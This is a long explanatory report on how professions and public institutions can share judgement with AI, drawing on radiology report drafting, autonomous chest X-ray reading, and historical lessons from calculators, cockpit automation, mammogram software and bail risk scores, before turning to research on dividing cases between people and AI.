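# Designing institutions for judgement shared between people and AI

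## What changes when an institution shares judgement with AI

Professions, schools, courts and public agencies produce judgements that other people have to rely on, such as diagnoses, grades, verdicts and decisions on benefit claims. These are institutions, or lasting sets of roles, rules and shared expectations, and they developed on the assumption that expert judgement comes from trained people. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now supply part of that judgement. The result is shared judgement, meaning a decision to which both a person and an AI system contribute, whoever formally makes it. The change came early to radiology, the reading of medical images, and researchers have measured it more closely there than in most fields.

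### A department where AI writes the first draft

At Northwestern Medicine, a hospital system based in Chicago, an AI model can draft a report before a radiologist opens the X-ray. After the X-ray is taken, a server sends the images and a few clinical details to the model, which writes a draft in a median of three seconds. The draft appears in the dictation software radiologists already use, and the radiologist checks, edits and signs it. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) liken this to the older routine of a senior radiologist correcting a trainee's draft.

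The study compared 11,980 reports that radiologists had written with an AI draft between November 2023 and April 2024 with a matched set of 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before they had the tool. The average time per report fell by 15.5%, from 189 seconds to 160. Reviewers who did not know which reports had started as AI drafts rated 800 of them, half from each group, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later had to correct 16 of the earlier reports and 17 of the AI-assisted ones. The time saving looks real, since a comparison group of radiologists without the tool showed no such change. The safety result is weaker because the tool was not assigned at random, only 12 radiologists read the chest images and 15 the others, and corrections are so rare that the study could have missed a small change in either direction.

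The team also searched the drafts for signs of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that can kill quickly. Across 97,651 X-rays, their program raised 78 flags, 56 of them correct, and caught 24 of the 33 urgent, unexpected cases. It produced a flag after about 24 seconds, while radiologists notified the clinical team after a median of 24.5 minutes. Northwestern University's *New AI transforms radiology with speed, accuracy never seen before* (2025) lists the flagging among the system's benefits, but no clinician saw the flags during the study.

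Northwestern could introduce the drafts with little disruption because radiology already had a routine in which someone junior writes the report, someone senior checks it, and everyone knows whose name is on it. Such routines are part of how institutions support judgement. Institutions allocate decisions, certify competence, check work, assign blame when a judgement goes wrong, hear appeals from people who dispute it, and train successors.

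All six questions need new answers if the radiologist is removed. In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) examine a proposal to let AI report normal chest X-rays in the United Kingdom with no human reader. There is strong pressure to do this because the country has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. But the profession has no agreed definition of "normal", which can differ between a healthy young patient and an old one with chronic lung disease. Nash and colleagues would judge the software's competence by the standards that the Royal College of Radiologists sets for human reporters.

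Checking becomes harder too. Hospitals audit their radiologists by looking for discrepancies between reports. They can't do this when no radiologist is involved, so Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample. It is also unclear who is to blame for mistakes, because manufacturers' instructions usually make the professional who uses the tool responsible for the result, which is hard to apply when there is no such professional. Patients would need a way to opt out and a way to ask for a radiologist's opinion. These would give them contestability, an affected person's practical ability to learn of a decision, challenge it and have it changed. Trainees would lose the ordinary images from which they learn what normal looks like, and experienced radiologists might become worse at recognising it. That would be deskilling, which is when relying on a tool reduces a person's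 unaided performance (how well they do the task with no AI available).

### Thinking as the work of people and tools together

Testing the software alone would reveal almost none of these effects. Researchers who study skilled work faced the same problem long before modern AI, and they responded by studying the whole working group together with its equipment.

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins describes how a team of up to ten people fixed the position of the USS Palau about every three minutes when the ship was close to land. Two of them stood on opposite sides of the ship and took the compass bearings of three landmarks through a sighting device. They called the bearings over an intercom to a recorder, who wrote them in a log and repeated them aloud. A plotter then drew the bearings as lines on the chart with a special protractor, and the point where the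 lines crossed gave the ship's position.

No one on the bridge worked out the position alone. The log served as the team's memory, and the chart let them draw lines instead of doing trigonometry. Hutchins called this distributed cognition. In his view, a system of people and tools can do the thinking, and researchers should study the system as a whole. In redesigning such a system, the handovers deserve as much attention as the individual jobs. Suppose the navy had replaced the recorder with a device that sent each bearing silently to the chart. The fix might have come faster, but nobody would have heard a wrong bearing, and junior sailors could have learned less by listening.

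*Channels and Substrates* (2026) applies distributed cognition to AI and criticises treating an AI system as an independent agent dropped into a workflow. It proposes building the computing into the instruments and displays that people already share. Northwestern's drafts, which arrive inside the dictation software, come fairly close to this. Distributed cognition is limited as a guide to institutions because it explains how a system reaches an answer but not who should be responsible for it. A navy, for example, still holds the captain responsible when a ship runs aground.

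Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who founded the field of cognitive systems engineering in the early 1980s, reached a similar view by considering accidents. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor, and existing theories of safety could not explain how. Hollnagel and Woods proposed treating people and machines as one unit, a joint cognitive system, and studying how well that unit does its job.

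Pairing a person with AI produces augmentation if the pair does better than the person alone, and synergy if it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Northwestern's drafts produced augmentation in speed but no measurable gain in accuracy. We can't tell from the study whether they produced synergy, because the reviewers rated only the finished reports and not the unedited drafts.

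Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, extends the joint cognitive system to AI by modelling the software as a second agent that perceives a situation, interprets it and predicts what comes next, while the person leads. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, reports that critics such as the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman worry that talk of human-AI teams will weaken human control. Xu responds by making final human authority a requirement of the framework. This requirement is a choice about values, and it does not show that a person with final authority will use it well.

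A hospital contains many joint cognitive systems that use one another's outputs. Xu calls such a network a joint cognitive ecosystem and gives the example of road traffic, where safety depends on coordination among drivers, cars, traffic systems and command centres. *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (2025) uses a similar term, "collective cognitive ecology", for the minds, media and machines that people share. This report uses the plainer "cognitive ecosystem" for both.

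The idea matters because units that each work well can still combine badly. Huang and colleagues describe a patient with a large collapsed lung whom the emergency department sent home based on a preliminary reading that had missed it. A senior radiologist's second look caught the error, but only after the patient had left, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. The silent flagging program had a similar timing problem. Because location data and earlier reports reached the records system late, the program raised six flags for patients who did not meet the criteria.

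Ecosystems also produce correlated errors, mistakes that many decision-makers make together because they rely on the same source. Northwestern's program missed nine urgent cases, eight of which the radiologists themselves had called small, suspected or uncertain. If a model tends to miss such cases, the problem affects every department that uses it, whereas the same tendency in a single radiologist affects one worklist.

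### What one hospital can decide

Northwestern Medicine is an organisation working within an institution, the profession of radiology, with its training, licences, standards and law. An organisation can make many of the design choices itself. Northwestern chose which locations and imaging sections got the drafts first, and it could change those choices. *Human–AI collaborative decision-making as an organization design problem* deals with choices at this level, and sorts them by how human and algorithm divide the work and how the two are set up to learn.

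Hospitals cannot make some other choices themselves, because regulation limits what they can do. Nash and colleagues interpret the UK's medical radiation rules as requiring a human signature on every report, which makes autonomous reporting illegal. They want the professional colleges, regulators, manufacturers, clinicians and patients to work out the terms together. Regulation is also a constraint for New York's public hospital system, the largest in the United States. According to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026), its chief executive told a conference that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulation permitted it, and pointed to AI's record on breast cancer.

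### Three ways to share a decision

How much an institution has to change depends on how it divides judgement between people and AI. When AI advises, a person forms the judgement and treats the AI's output as one input among several. When AI decides and a person reviews, the person accepts or changes the AI's answer. When AI decides alone, no one looks at an individual case unless something prompts them to.

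Human review means a person checks an AI output, before or after it takes effect, and can change it. An override occurs when the reviewer departs from the AI's recommendation. The danger in any review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Northwestern's AI formally only advises, since the radiologist is the author of the report, but the radiologist's work has moved towards review. According to Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do*, Samir Abboud, the system's chief of emergency radiology, could once finish a report in as little as 75 seconds and now checks the AI's version in about 45. The radiologists in the study still edited the drafts heavily. For every 100 words in a typical draft, they made changes amounting to 31 words for chest X-rays and 63 for other X-rays, though some of those edits were surely matters of style.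 If those numbers fell towards zero while the drafts stayed the same, the department would have handed more of the judgement to the AI without anyone having decided to.

AI drafting of radiology reports is spreading beyond one hospital system. In June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration gave breakthrough device designation to an Aidoc product that drafts chest X-ray reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The designation speeds up review but is not an approval. Hospitals can also have more than one person review each AI draft. In the trial reported in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists edited AI drafts and a senior radiologist finalised them. The juniors' reports had a mean quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for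 juniors who wrote their own.

AI already decides alone in a few places. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, removes chest X-rays from the radiologist's worklist when it rates them as normal with high confidence, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra to acquire AI radiology developer Oxipit*. This is selective automation, in which AI decides the cases where it is confident and people decide the rest.

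Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, tested another company's software for this kind of sorting at five UK hospital sites, without letting it affect care. The software classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal, and experts later found 31 clinically significant misses among them, which the paper reports as 0.05% of all the X-rays. For a hospital that wants to leave the "normal" X-rays unread, the miss rate among those X-rays is more useful, and it is about one in 400. Whether that is too many depends on how often radiologists would have missed something in the same X-rays.

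Many people do not yet support AI working alone in radiology. In an informal poll by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), 68.4% of respondents sided with a speaker who argued that AI was not yet fit to read chest X-rays by itself. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

### What AI can do in late 2026

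Northwestern's specialised model writes X-ray reports, and engineers trained it on the hospital system's own records. The leading systems of late 2026 are general-purpose. One model can draft a legal brief, mark an essay, interpret an image, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. An institution that approves such a system for one job cannot assume that staff will use it only for that job.

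The systems also change within months. Xu's chapter, dated 2026, gives OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 as examples of powerful AI, but by December of that year both companies had newer generations on the market. An audit, a training course or a study can easily describe a version that nobody uses any more. The Northwestern figures come from a model that was in use in early 2024.

The hardest change for institutions is that AI often outperforms the people who check it. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* brings together studies in which AI detected 97.8% of abnormal chest X-rays on average, while radiologists detected between 53.6% and 95.5%. Detection rates alone overstate the performance of software that raises many false alarms, and the software in the UK trial recognised only 35% of normal images as normal. The gap also closes when whole reports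 are compared. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* summarises one large study in which readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. Even rough parity undermines the traditional assumption that the checker knows more than the author. Reviewers will often make decisions worse by overriding an AI that judges better than they do, but if they never override it, they add only formal approval.

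An institution that shares judgement with AI has to decide again who handles which cases, how people check the output and who answers for mistakes. It has to keep its experts skilled, train newcomers and test them by secure assessment (an examination whose conditions show what a student can do without unapproved help). It also has to give the people it judges a real way to appeal and keep some opinions independent of AI. Finally, it has to settle how much authority AI should have, and some critics hold that AI destroys institutions altogether.

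## Lessons from calculators, autopilots, screening software and risk scores

Schools, airlines, hospitals and courts gave part of an expert's work to machines long before the current generation of AI. Four of these are useful comparisons because researchers kept studying them for years after people began using them. They are the pocket calculator, the automated cockpit, the software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays), and the statistical score that predicts how a person will behave.

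### Calculators and the split exam

Calculators became cheap enough for classrooms in the 1970s. Children could now use them for arithmetic, which teachers valued partly for its own sake and partly as evidence that a child understood numbers. Opponents feared that children who used calculators would never learn to calculate, while supporters wanted to spend the saved time on harder problems. In 1980 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, the main US association in the field, recommended calculators at every grade level. Protesters picketed its annual meeting in 1986.

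Barton, of the mathematics department at Brigham Young University–Hawaii, writes that an early reviewer, Marilyn Suydam, found 75 studies of calculator use from the late 1960s and the 1970s. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance* reviewed 34 studies. In the typical design, one or more classes used calculators in their mathematics lessons, other classes did not, and both groups took a test before and after. The calculator classes computed better, especially when they could use calculators on the final test. There was little sign that they understood concepts better, and their general attitude to mathematics did not improve.

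Pupils usually get sums right with a calculator, so schools needed to know how using one affected their unaided performance. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies and found that calculator use improved basic skills in every grade except the fourth, when American children are nine or ten. One exception among many grades could be chance, but we would also expect it if calculators do most harm to children who are still learning the arithmetic.

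*Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000), a doctoral dissertation, combined 53 studies, and the version Ellington published in 2003 covered 54. Pupils became better at calculation and problem solving when calculators were part of the teaching and the testing. When the tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but Ellington found no overall harm to pupils' skills. These results average across four-function and graphing calculators, and across young children and teenagers, so schools can't use them to decide when to introduce which device.

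Examiners dealt with the remaining doubt by testing students both with and without calculators. Since 1995 the Advanced Placement calculus exam, which American students take for university credit, has required a graphing calculator for some questions and banned it for others. In England, pupils who take the national mathematics exam at 16 sit one paper without a calculator and two with one. Arrangements like these came roughly two decades after the first classroom calculators. A split exam gives schools a reason to keep teaching arithmetic, and it shows employers and universities what a student can do each way.

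### Autopilots and the skills pilots keep

Cockpit automation took over much of the work of flying. The autopilot and autothrottle move the controls, and a display called the flight director shows a pilot who is flying by hand which movements to make. For navigation, the flight management computer tracks the aircraft's position, calculates distances and fuel, and turns the aircraft towards each new point on the route. Another system monitors the instruments and warns the crew when one fails.

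In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, explained why automation might make the human job harder. Designers automate because they think of operators as unreliable, but they can only automate the tasks they know how to specify. The operator keeps the rest, which tend to be strange and difficult. The operator must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. Because something has already gone wrong by then, taking over requires more skill than normal running did, but the operator now gets less practice.

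People are also poorly suited to monitoring automated systems. Even motivated people struggle to keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. And if the designer chose a computer because it can weigh more information faster than a person can, a person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge also saw that the first supervisors of an automated plant would have learned the work by doing it by hand, while their successors would not. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators would practise least.

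Psychologists already knew that practice mattered more for some flying skills than for others. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them from flying for four months, then retested them. The pilots still handled the controls well but had become much worse at remembering procedures, doing mental arithmetic and picturing where the aircraft was. US rules on recent experience fit this pattern. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly in clear conditions with no passengers, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months.

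Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested whether the same pattern appears in people who fly constantly but leave much of the work to automation. They put 16 working airline pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and removed the automation piece by piece. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, but the group's hand flying held up fairly well. The clearest weakness came during the busy moments when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. In one of the hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets during this manoeuvre.

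Navigation without the computer went much worse. All 16 pilots had learned the older radio method in training, but none still practised it. Only one completed the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing without a significant error. Three went below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. They could still operate the radio equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

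The researchers then secretly switched off the automatic warnings and made instruments fail. When the altimeter began to lag behind the aircraft's real altitude, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against another altimeter, and 12 strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 of the 16 slowed the aircraft until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times. This kind of failure killed people in 2009, when ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft into the sea.

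Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. With the full automation on, pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. This fits the idea that pilots keep their thinking skills by following what the computer is doing, although weaker navigators might instead be more easily distracted. The experiment had only sixteen volunteers, and nobody had tested them before they moved to automated aircraft, so it is stronger evidence that their skills were weak than that they had declined.

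The US Federal Aviation Administration acted about three decades after computerised cockpits entered airline service. In January 2013 it issued a safety alert urging airlines to encourage hand flying when conditions allow. In 2022 it issued broader guidance on managing the flight path, which included advice that airlines set policies for manual flight. Both documents are advisory. Hand flying alone would exercise the skill that the pilots in Casner's study had kept best, but they needed practice in navigating without the computer and diagnosing odd instrument readings, which the usual training did not seem to provide. Pilots who reported practising with such readings at their airline did no better in the simulator, perhaps because they had rehearsed the same few failures each time.

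Flying became far safer over the decades when airlines automated, and automation was one of the reasons. Its drawbacks showed up in rare events, which are hard to see in routine statistics.

### Mammogram software and the order of evidence

Computer-aided detection took over a small part of a radiologist's search. According to *Expanding Horizons*, the first approved product, the ImageChecker M1000, looked for clusters of bright spots that might be calcium deposits and for masses with lines radiating from them. Its developers had trained it on only several hundred cases. *The Current State of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging and Nuclear Medicine* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998 and required radiologists to interpret the images before looking at the software's marks. The institution changed very little, because the same radiologist did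 the same reading and then took a second look wherever the software had left a mark.

Even after the software was approved, radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans, increased what it paid for the software, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. These figures come from *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). The early evidence for the software came mostly from laboratory tests on selected mammograms. These tests showed that it could mark cancers, but not how radiologists would respond to the marks in routine screening, where nearly all the women are healthy.

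The first large study of ordinary practice appeared in 2007, nine years after approval. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities adopted the software during that period, so the researchers could compare their results before and after adoption, and also compare them with the 36 facilities that never adopted it. At those seven, specificity (the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared) fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that radiologists caught, rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the difference could have been chance. Radiologists found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before adoption and 4.20 after.

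The researchers estimated that it would take about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies to find one more cancer, which might be an early form that would not have spread. The harm was easier to establish than the lack of benefit, because only 156 women at the adopting facilities developed cancer while the software was in use, too few to measure sensitivity precisely. The researchers calculated that a proper test of the benefit would require about 750,000 mammograms.

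Lehman and colleagues came close to that number, analysing 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, about 496,000 of them with the software. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it. Specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience doesn't explain the result. The study was not randomised, so clinics may have used the software on harder cases, although the analysis adjusted for age, time since the last mammogram and several other factors.

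More worryingly, the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis, but they point to an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to report certain visible lesions when the software had not marked them. If that happens in clinics, radiologists are treating a missing mark as reassurance, a form of automation bias. The FDA's read-first rule was supposed to prevent this, but it is hard to enforce on someone working alone at a screen.

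The same kind of software added nothing to a single reader's accuracy in American clinics, but it looked like a possible substitute for a second reader in England, where two people normally read each mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography (2008)* reports a randomised trial of 31,057 women that tested whether one reader with the software could match two readers without it. The single reader found about the same share of cancers and recalled slightly more women.

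*How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* reports that by 2016 more than 92% of US facilities with digital mammography had a detection system. Lehman and colleagues put the cost at over $400 million a year. Medicare stopped paying separately for the software in 2018, twenty years after approval, according to UCLA Health. Drawing on this history, the physicians Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee want Medicare to pay for new AI tools when patients do better, not merely when the tools perform well in artificial tests.

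### Statistical scores and the judges who ignored them

The oldest of the four disputes is about who should do the final weighing of evidence. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which a professional considers the facts and forms an opinion, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the facts in a fixed way. He found about 20 studies that compared the two methods on questions such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend, and the formula did as well or better in almost all of them.

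Later reviews confirmed this with far more data. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, cover 136 studies and describe the formula as almost always equal or superior. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found an average advantage of about 10%. The formula was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and in most of the rest the two methods performed about equally well. A separate synthesis of 67 studies of mental health predictions found a 13% gain for the formula in its strictest sample.

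Professionals are often good at collecting information, for example by noticing something in an interview. They are worse at combining it, partly because they weigh the same fact differently from one case to the next. The research therefore supports having people gather the facts and a formula combine them. It gives less support to the arrangement courts chose, in which a formula produces a score and a judge decides what to do with it.

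Kentucky is the best-documented example. The state had used some kind of risk score since the 1970s, but not consistently. In 2011 a law made the score a compulsory part of decisions about bail and release before trial. For defendants with a low or moderate score, the default became release without a money bond, though judges could override it. Kentucky's prisons and jails were expensive, and legislators hoped the scores would reduce the number of people in them.

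If judges had always followed the default, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that it rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and fell below its pre-reform level within a couple of years. The median judge released only 37% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without a money bond, overriding the default about two-thirds of the time.

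The score had a larger effect on the terms of release. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people who went free without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but that more than half of this gain had gone by the beginning of 2016. Megan Stevenson, who carried out the research, told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways." Many of the people who no longer had to post bail would probably have paid it and gone home anyway, which would explain why total releases rose so little.

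Some overrides may have been right, since a judge can know things the score leaves out, and the researchers measured release rates, not how accurately judges predicted behaviour. But some Kentucky judges released more than 70% of these defendants without a money bond, while others released almost none. Differences that large are hard to explain by the facts of individual cases. *Judging Risk* found similar variation in how judges use risk assessment, and divided opinions about it in a survey of judges.

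Stevenson and Doleac suggest that incentives explain this. Voters may punish a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime, but they rarely notice when a judge jails someone harmless. Kentucky elects its judges. In Virginia, where the legislature appoints judges, a similar score for sentencing also had almost no effect, and the share of eligible offenders diverted from prison or jail went from 34% to 33%. New Jersey introduced a score as part of a wider bail reform, and its jail population fell sharply. Its governor appoints judges, and two successive governors supported the reform. Because New Jersey changed several things at once, we can't credit either the score or the appointment system alone.

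A recommendation can also protect a judge who wants to be lenient, since it gives the judge something to point to if the decision turns out badly. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used the Kentucky reform to separate the effect of a tool's recommendations from the effect of its risk predictions. Judges saw the same predictions as before, but the recommendations changed, and that change alone affected bail decisions. The protection works only if the public respects the tool. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments (2025)* examines judges' worry that relying on a score that misrepresents someone's risk will damage their legitimacy.

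### What the four cases have in common

A tool's accuracy was a poor guide to what happened after an institution adopted it. Mammogram software could find cancers in the laboratory without helping radiologists find more of them in clinics. Statistical formulas beat professionals in many studies, but most of that advantage could disappear once a judge was free to set the formula aside. Some radiologists may have relied too much on the software, while judges paid too little attention to the scores. In both cases the outcome depended on how people used the tool's output, which testing the tool alone could not have shown.

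The rules around a tool often mattered more than the tool. American clinics adopted mammogram software after Medicare raised its payments. Pupils' measured gains from calculators depended on whether they could use them in the test, and Kentucky judges who were given risk scores also had to consider their own elections. An institution planning to share judgement with AI should therefore look at who gets paid, who gets blamed and what exams reward. Training people to use the tool won't do much if those incentives discourage them from applying what they learn.

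Good evidence also arrived late, and some of it depended on luck. The 2007 mammogram study was possible because a few facilities adopted the software while most did not. Researchers would have had far less to compare if every clinic had adopted it at once. Institutions can create this comparison deliberately by introducing a tool in some places before others and recording results from the start. Kentucky shows that they also need to keep measuring, because the results at six months would have looked like a success.

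Evidence on lost skill is more mixed. Pupils who used calculators mostly kept their basic skills, whereas the airline pilots performed poorly at navigation they no longer practised. One likely reason is that schools kept teaching and testing arithmetic, while the airlines had little reason to test old-fashioned navigation. The pilots struggled to keep track of the situation and work out what had gone wrong, a weakness that is easy to miss because a person can look competent until the machine fails. Doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI have since shown signs of losing skill too.

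### Where the comparison with current AI breaks down

All four tools were narrow. A calculator does arithmetic, the ImageChecker looked for two kinds of mark, and Kentucky's score predicted missed court dates and new crimes. Institutions could therefore say exactly which part of the job the machine did and build a rule around it, as examiners did when they split the mathematics exam into papers with and without calculators. General AI models are not limited to one part of a job, and schools are still working out an equivalent of the no-calculator paper.

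The older tools also gave little or no explanation. Screening software marked areas on a mammogram without giving reasons, and a risk score at best showed which facts had added points. Current models can write out their reasons in fluent prose, which might help a reviewer find a mistake that a bare score would have hidden, but might also make a wrong answer more convincing. We can't tell from the historical cases which effect is stronger.

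Failures of these earlier tools were also easier to notice. Even with the automatic warnings off, nearly every pilot in Casner's experiment saw that something was wrong with the instruments, and a falling airspeed eventually set off an alarm. A false sentence in an AI-written report, however, looks like the true ones around it. A pilot may have only seconds to take over, while a radiologist or benefits officer can usually stop and think. Bainbridge's concern about emergency takeover therefore applies less to most office work, but her concern about checking a machine that has more information than its supervisor applies more. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a software practitioner's blog post, applies Bainbridge's 1983 paper to AI agents that work while a person monitors them. Bainbridge distrusted that arrangement most, but the post relies on analogy and offers no measurements.

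Current AI is also much better than some of its predecessors. The history of mammogram software is a reason to demand evidence before paying for a tool, but the failure of a program trained on several hundred cases is not a good reason to expect modern software to fail. Newer software has produced encouraging results in MASAI, a large randomised trial in Sweden.

The speed at which AI models are replaced is the hardest difference to deal with. The Boeing 747-400 entered service in 1989, and Casner and colleagues could still learn something useful from testing its pilots 25 years later. Lehman and colleagues published in 2015 on mammograms from 2003 to 2009, and their findings still mattered because clinics were using broadly similar software. A study that slow would now describe an AI model that had been replaced years earlier. Findings about people's attention, habits and incentives should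 last longer than findings about any one model's accuracy. To check the accuracy of the model it uses, an institution would have to keep its own test cases and have its own staff run them each time the supplier changes the system.

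## Dividing cases between people and AI

An institution that has tested an AI system on its own cases knows how often the system is right, but it still has to decide which cases the AI should settle, which should go to people, and whether they should see the AI's answer first. The simplest arrangement is to show everyone the AI's advice and leave every decision to a person. Researchers have tested this arrangement far more than any other, and on average it makes poor use of a good AI.

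### What happens on average when people get AI advice

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, giving 370 comparisons. To compare tasks as different as classifying images and writing code, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64. Compared with the better of the person and the AI, however, the pair scored −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so someone who knew which was better would, on average, have got better results by using that one alone.

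The result depended heavily on who was better at the task alone. Combining people and AI produced synergy where people were better (g = 0.46) and a loss where the AI was better (g = −0.54). One team had used the same experimental design on several tasks, with AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI, while people who are bad at it can't tell good advice from bad, but they did not test this. If they are right, synergy will become harder to achieve as AI improves, because fewer people will be better than the AI they consult.

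Most of the comparisons concerned choices among fixed options, where the average loss was 0.27. When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together had an average gain of 0.19, but this could be chance because there were only 34 comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 is far too uncertain to rely on. So although the meta-analysis is good evidence about AI advice, it provides almost none about dividing the work.

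Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for studies of generative AI, read them and extract the numbers. The agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers by late October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (−0.35), although only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that tested the AI alone. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This pattern is a reason to test divided work, but it does not yet prove that dividing work succeeds, because it is a correlation across very different experiments and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

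The disappointing results may also reflect how little chance participants had to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical participant had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never learned which answers were correct. Only ten papers included outcome feedback, which means telling people the right answer after each case. With feedback, the pair scored 0.12 against the better of the person and the AI alone, compared with −0.17 without it. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, with scores of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it.

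Of these four figures, only the −0.31 is clearly different from zero. None of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so those that offered it may have differed in other ways. The idea is still plausible, because people can learn from an explanation when to trust an AI only if they find out whether it was right. Many institutions would struggle to provide this feedback. A judge who jails someone before trial never learns how that person would have behaved if released. A hospital can do better, for example by sending biopsy results to the radiologist who read the image.

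### Finding the cases where a person helps

An institution could test several rules for dividing cases and keep the best, but there are too many possible rules to test them all. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; last updated August 2026) offers a shortcut for yes-or-no decisions. It requires the AI to be calibrated, which means, for example, that 80% of the statements it rates 80% likely to be true are true.

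If that probability is x, an AI deciding alone answers "true" when x is above one half and "false" when x is below. It is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), the larger of the two numbers. It is right 90% of the time when x is 0.9 or 0.1, and 50% of the time when x is 0.5.

The other quantity is V(x), the chance that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing x. The institution measures it by showing people cases with many different values of x and recording how often they are right. It then automates every case where max(x, 1 − x) is higher than V(x) and sends the rest to people. It doesn't need to know why people make mistakes, because V(x) already includes the effect of any carelessness, overconfidence or suspicion of computers.

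A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the AI alone, since they could always copy its answer. Automation therefore improves accuracy only because real people reject good advice too often.

The same curve shows how much to tell people about the cases they do receive. Suppose the AI rates one case at 0.5 and another at 0.9. The institution could show both numbers, or show their average, 0.7, for each case. Showing the average gains nothing if people's accuracy at 0.7 is no higher than the average of their accuracy at 0.5 and at 0.9. If this holds throughout the curve, the curve is convex and the best policy is to show the exact number. It can fail to hold if people stop trying when the AI is confident.

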